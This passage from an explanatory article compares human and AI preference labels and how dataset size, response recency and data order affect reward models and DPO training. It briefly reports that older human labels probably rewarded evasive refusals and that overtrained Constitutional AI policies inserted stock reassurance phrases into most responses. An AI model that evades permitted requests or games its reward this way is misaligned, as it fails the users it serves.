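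The judge's skill also limits what a reward model can learn from it, because a reward model that imitated the judge perfectly would reproduce its mistakes. When Liu and colleagues relabeled their gold pairs with language models alone, the labels matched the human ones on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective pairs.

This cap isn't absolute, because a reward model can average out the random part of the error. Liu and colleagues combined all their AI judges into one panel, which scored 86.0 on average across seven benchmarks. The best reward model trained only on the 26 million pairs scored 85.8, and adding flipped pairs raised this to 88.6. But the panel remained ahead on the two benchmarks that test mainly for correct answers. The reward model also benefited from human guidance, so its lead elsewhere isn't evidence that a model trained on AI labels alone can outperform the judges that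 produced them.

### How many AI labels replace one human label

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement for training in *Human or Synthetic?* They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on either human or AI comparisons, with equal budgets for each. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, then applied DPO. A human comparison cost an estimated $1.30, while an AI comparison cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization. For $1,000, they could therefore buy 769 human comparisons, 98,000 AI comparisons for helpfulness, or 52,000 AI comparisons for summarization.

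At equal cost, AI data matched or beat human data every time, but the results differ when one counts comparisons instead of dollars. On helpfulness, models trained on AI data improved quickly over the first few hundred dollars and then leveled off or got worse. For two of the three models, 10,000 human comparisons from HelpSteer3 produced a higher win rate than any amount of AI data tested, up to 98,000 comparisons.

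Summarization gave the opposite result. Most of the improvement came from the first $100 of AI data, or about 5,000 comparisons, and the best AI-trained models beat those trained on 10,000 human comparisons. One model's win rate fell from 41% with no training to 20% with 230 human comparisons, and reached only 53% with 12,000.

The AI labels may not explain this result. A modern 8-billion-parameter model wrote the responses in the AI dataset, while the human comparisons came from OpenAI's 2020 summarization project. Every model began by imitating the chosen responses, so better summaries could have improved the results whether humans or an AI labeled them. The win rates also came from another language model's judgments. That model agreed with two human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other, but they checked only 50 comparisons per task.

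A better test would keep the responses fixed and change only the annotator. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, built such data by having Gemini 3 Flash relabel 155,577 pairs that users of Arena (formerly LMArena) had judged. They weighted each comparison, adjusting the weights to improve the reward model's results on a small, carefully chosen target set. A weighted mixture of human and AI labels beat both human labels alone and the same mixture with equal weights.

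Banerjee and colleagues, by contrast, weighted all comparisons equally and found that mixing human and AI data did not beat using the better source alone. AI labels can therefore add to human ones, but counting every comparison equally is a poor way to measure how much they add. Even when the reward model trained only on human comparisons, the weights reduced its loss on science, mathematics and coding questions by 15%.

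For evaluation, there is an actual exchange rate. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would approve of a model's answers, and has a few human labels and unlimited AI labels. The human labels are needed to estimate and correct the AI judge's bias. With ρ as the correlation between human and AI labels, the AI labels can at best multiply the effective number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²).

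Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that AI labels can at most double the effective number of human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging. 1,000 human labels plus any number of AI labels are then worth at most 2,000 human labels. Simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that AI labels multiplied the effective number by about 1.5 when ρ² was 0.4, slightly below the theoretical maximum of 1.67. The limit doesn't apply directly to training, which aims for a better policy rather than an unbiased estimate.

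### Human and AI comparisons in one total

Some datasets use human labels for one purpose and AI labels for another. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained its reward model on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness. AI labeled 57% of the 318,127 comparisons overall, but it labeled all of those about harmlessness.

To make the AI comparisons, Anthropic gave a language model a conversation, two possible responses and one of 16 written principles, such as choosing the less harmful response. The label was the probability the model assigned to each response, rather than a simple choice. In one version, the model reasoned step by step before answering. This made its probabilities too extreme, so Anthropic limited them to between 40% and 60%.

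These soft labels train a reward model differently from ordinary ones. With an ordinary label that A is better, the pairwise loss keeps falling as the score gap grows. With a soft label that gives A a 60% probability of being better, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and rises if the gap grows further. A comparison with a soft label still adds one to the total, though it pushes the model's scores to change much less.

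Crowdworkers found the resulting policies much more harmless than Anthropic's earlier ones. But the experiment doesn't show that AI labels were better than human labels, because Anthropic now told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones, while the older human comparisons had probably rewarded evasion. With too much training, the new policies also began to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most responses to harmful prompts.

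### What developers disclose about current models

Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Developers do disclose some of their methods. According to Lambert, NVIDIA's recent Nemotron models used both human comparisons from the data company Scale AI and feedback from language models. The reports on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, and on Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 describe training with DPO.

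AI-labeled data is easier to find. Ai2 has published the preference data for Tülu 3 and several OLMo 2 models, so Liu and colleagues could download and test it. But a comparison may not contain a judgment. In the Olmo 3 dataset, for example, the larger model's response always counted as the better one.

Human preference data is much scarcer than AI-labeled data. The largest recent public sets that Lambert names are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, and as of 2026 no open model comes with a full record of its human data. Outsiders can therefore sometimes count the AI comparisons used to train the newest models, but they usually can't tell how many human judgments went into the training or how people made them.

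## Separating more data from newer data

Suppose a developer trains a new version of a model on 30,000 more comparisons than the last one, and people prefer the new version. The extra comparisons may have caused the improvement, but other things usually change in the same round. The newer comparisons tend to involve better responses and harder prompts, the annotators have had more practice, and the developer may have improved the training method. At Anthropic and Meta, most of these changed along with the size of the dataset, so progress from version to version doesn't isolate the effect of having more comparisons.

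A researcher who divides the improvement by the number of added comparisons gets

apparent effect per comparison = true effect per comparison + (effect of everything else that changed) / (comparisons added).

The last term is zero only if the other changes had no effect or canceled out. Statistical adjustment can't remove it when there are only a few versions. Llama 2-Chat has five versions, but even a linear model of the five factors that changed (number of comparisons, responses, prompts, annotators and method) has six unknowns, one for each factor and one for the starting level.

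The table shows how each of the other changes would probably distort the apparent effect of more comparisons.

| Change between rounds | Apparent effect on the policy's quality | Apparent effect on the reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Better responses to compare | Too large | Too small if each round's test uses its own data |
| Harder prompts | Too large on a fixed, hard test; too small if the test gets harder too | Too small if each round's test uses its own data |
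| More skilled annotators | Too large | Too large |
| Better training method | Too large | Too large if the reward model's training also improved |

These are only tendencies. A change of method can also do harm, as it may have done to the rhymes of Llama 2-Chat's V3.

### Two dataset sizes and two sources of responses

A developer can separate the effect of more comparisons from that of newer ones by training four policies from the same starting model with the same settings. Each policy is trained on either 15,000 or 45,000 comparisons, using responses from either the developer's first policy or its latest one. The invented numbers below show how often people prefer each trained policy's responses to the starting model's.

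| Comparisons | First policy's responses | Latest policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 55% | 61% |
| 45,000 | 58% | 70% |

In this example, tripling the dataset adds 3 points with the first policy's responses and three times as much, 9 points, with the latest policy's, so the average effect of size is 6 points. Using newer responses adds 6 points with 15,000 comparisons and 12 points with 45,000, so the average effect of recency is 9 points. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of size, 9 − 3 = 6 points.

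An ordinary series of versions has only two of these four cells. The early version has few comparisons of old responses (55%), and the late version has many comparisons of newer ones (70%). The average effects of size and recency always add up to the difference between those two cells, here 15 points, but the two cells don't show how to divide it. All three of these invented cases have the same early and late versions:

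| Case | 45,000 old | 15,000 new | Average effect of size | Average effect of recency | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 58% | 61% | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Size does nearly all the work | 69% | 56% | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither helps without the other | 55% | 55% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

Attributing the whole improvement to size would give an estimate of 0.5 points per 1,000 comparisons, compared with an average of 0.2 in the first case. Adding a middle version with 30,000 comparisons and responses from an intermediate policy wouldn't separate the effects of size and recency, because both would still rise together.

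A developer who has kept the first policy can run this experiment late in a project. The same annotators can judge both policies' responses to the same prompts in the same weeks, in random order, so that the datasets don't differ in prompts or annotators. The experiment needs 45,000 comparisons from each policy, and the smaller datasets can be random subsets of these. At Lambert's estimate of $1 or more per human comparison, the 90,000 comparisons would cost at least $90,000.

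The experiment also needs a fairly large test. With 1,000 test judgments per policy, the margin of error in the example would be about 3 points for each average effect and 6 points for the interaction. The effects of size and recency would be clear, but the interaction would be borderline. Differences between training runs would add uncertainty, so the developer should train several policies for each cell.

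Anthropic's equal-size experiment roughly filled the 45,000 row, but it used a mixture of old and new responses instead of only new ones. Asghari and colleagues came closer to the full design by using a simulated annotator. Their "offline" method used only the starting policy's responses. Their "periodic" method trained a new policy after every 25,600 comparisons and used its responses for the next batch. Both methods restarted from the same initial model, trained on all the data so far and used much the same procedure. The periodic method did much better with the same number of comparisons, annotator and set of prompts, so the newer responses helped.

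Their results also hint that newer data helps much more as the dataset grows. Their most efficient method needed a tenth as many comparisons to match the offline method, and they project that with a million comparisons it would match the offline method trained on a billion. But this projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset they tested, and newer responses were only one part of the efficient method.

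### The same comparisons in a different order

In the two-by-two design, recency is a property of the dataset. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that the point at which a policy trains on each comparison can also matter.

One study compared two ways of using the same preference dataset, with an 11-billion-parameter gold model judging responses in place of people. In offline training, the policy learned directly from the dataset. In online training, a smaller preference model was first trained on the dataset, then labeled new pairs of responses that the policy wrote throughout its training. Both methods used the same settings and the same loss, IPO, which is closely related to DPO. The online policies received no extra judgments from the gold model, but they generally won more often at the same KL divergence.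 Their best results were also higher on all four datasets, which covered summarization, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and chatbot comparisons from Arena.

The researchers then saved all the pairs from an online run, about 128,000 of them, and used them for offline training.

| Data for offline training | Result |
|---|---|
| The online run's pairs, in their original order | Same as the online run |
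| The same pairs, slightly shuffled | About the same |
| The same pairs, fully shuffled | Little better than the original dataset, except on the Arena data |
| New pairs from the online run's final policy, labeled by the gold model | Only slightly better than the starting policy |

Shuffling changed neither the number of pairs nor their content, so neither can explain the loss. In the original order, the policy trained on each pair just after generating it. After shuffling, the policy could train early on responses that it was still very unlikely to generate. Slight shuffling did no harm, however, so the policy need not train on each pair immediately after generating it.

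The poor result with the final policy's pairs is especially relevant to counting rounds because these were the newest responses. They came from a policy with a high win rate and were labeled directly by the gold model, but they were far from what the starting policy would write. In another test, pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked better than pairs from two later policies. For offline training, then, how close the responses are to those of the policy being trained seems to matter more than how new they are. A developer who restarts from the original model and applies DPO only to the latest policy's comparisons could run into this problem.

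Shuffled data worked about as well as online training when the policy only learned to imitate the winning response in each pair. Shuffling hurt larger policies less on two of the three datasets in that test. The largest policy had 11 billion parameters, so the effect of shuffling could be smaller in today's leading models.

At Anthropic, human comparisons train only the reward model, and the policy learns from its own fresh responses however old the comparisons are. These results therefore don't imply that shuffling the comparisons would do similar harm there.

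### Later tests of on-policy data

Several later studies confirm the advantage of online training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the responses. On a length-corrected chat test, the model scored 27.3% before training. Training raised the score to 53.2% when they never updated the copy, 81.6% when they updated it every ten steps, and 83.1% when they updated it every step. On math problems, responses from a copy up to 100 steps old worked as well as fresh ones, though updating only every 100 steps made training unstable on chat. A fixed reward model or an automatic answer checker labeled the responses, so these gains required no new human comparisons.

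Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found the same advantage on summarization with equal numbers of training steps, but they doubt that on-policy responses are valuable in themselves. If a reward model trained on the original comparisons labels the new responses, the labels can't contain new information about what people prefer. When the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training and used the reward model to label the added responses, the win rate barely rose. Counting these model-labeled pairs as additional preference data would therefore be misleading.

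Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple standard from the comparisons, and the policy then only has to search for responses that meet it. As support, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy. This explanation doesn't obviously account for the shuffling result, because the same preference model labeled both the shuffled and the ordered pairs.

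In another experiment, the original comparisons all involved summaries from the starting policy. Online training on more of that policy's summaries gave no clear gain over offline training. But the policy produced by offline training improved further when the researchers trained it on its own new summaries. Fresh responses seem to help when the policy has changed since the original comparisons were collected.

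Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) present the clearest counterexamples in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They trained models with DPO in one or two stages, using either fixed comparisons of other models' responses or new comparisons of responses from the model being trained. The same small preference model labeled both kinds of comparison. The table shows length-corrected win rates against reference responses.

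| Training data | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then fixed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

On-policy data worked better for Llama-3 at every stage, and fixed data worked better for Phi-2. Zephyr benefited more from fixed data at first and from on-policy data afterwards. Llama-3 and Zephyr likely differed in part because this Llama-3 model had already been through Meta's preference training, while the Zephyr model had only learned to imitate example responses. A weak model may produce too few good responses to learn from.

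Training Zephyr on fixed data and then on-policy data gave a win rate 11 points higher than the reverse order. The on-policy responses came from a trained model in the first case and from the original model in the second, so the difference isn't purely an effect of order.

Sun and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from better responses. After Zephyr had trained on fixed data, on-policy data raised its win rate by 12.5 points, while more fixed data raised it by 3.0. Comparisons of Llama-3's responses, which were better than the fixed ones but weren't Zephyr's own, raised it by 8.6. Better responses could therefore account for more than half of the on-policy data's advantage over more fixed data at that stage.

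The researchers suggest using the preference model to compare the policy's responses with the fixed ones, then training on whichever set wins more often. Before training, Llama-3's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, and these rates correctly predicted which data would work better in the first stage. The check failed for Zephyr after a stage of on-policy training.

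Mixing on-policy responses with responses from other models can also work better than using either alone. *AIR* (2025) used four pairs per prompt and matched the score gaps between the responses. Pairing one on-policy response with responses from other models scored 1.38 points higher than using only other models' responses and 2.56 points higher than using only on-policy ones. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) also reports better alignment from an equal mixture of the two with the same amount of data.

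"Off-policy" responses in these studies often come from other, sometimes stronger, models. When a developer trains successive versions of its own model, they usually come from an older and weaker version. Zephyr's success with fixed data is therefore little reason to expect a developer's old comparisons to work as well.

The number of rounds needed also depends on the method. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports steady gains from on-policy DPO, while some existing methods may get worse with more iterations. It also proves that, under its assumptions, a carefully designed choice of responses can guarantee convergence in two rounds.

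### What a study should report

A study of how behavior changes with preference training should report at least the following for each version:

- The cumulative number of comparisons, with human and AI labels counted separately. The number of distinct prompts is also useful.
- The size of every batch, and which batches trained the reward model and the policy. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta published the batch sizes but not which batches went into each version.
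- Which policy wrote each response. A collection date isn't enough, because developers often deploy several policies at once.
- Changes in the annotators, their instructions and the prompts they received. Asking annotators to judge a small set of old comparisons again in every batch would reveal whether their standards had shifted.
- Results on a fixed test set with comparisons from every batch, reported separately for each batch. *CharacterFlywheel* does this for four of its reward models. For policies, people should judge all the versions in the same period, on the same prompts.
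- Whether the version restarted from the base model or continued from the previous version.

Restarting affects both the amount and the order of training. Suppose there are three equal batches. A developer who restarts each time and trains on all the data so far processes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 batches' worth, while one who continues and trains only on the new batch processes 3. Either way, the final model has trained on the same comparisons, but continuing keeps them in chronological order, while restarting usually mixes them. *RLHF Workflow* describes its decision to continue as a change in the order of the data and reports no loss in performance. The shuffling experiment suggests that changing the order could sometimes make a large difference with DPO and similar methods.
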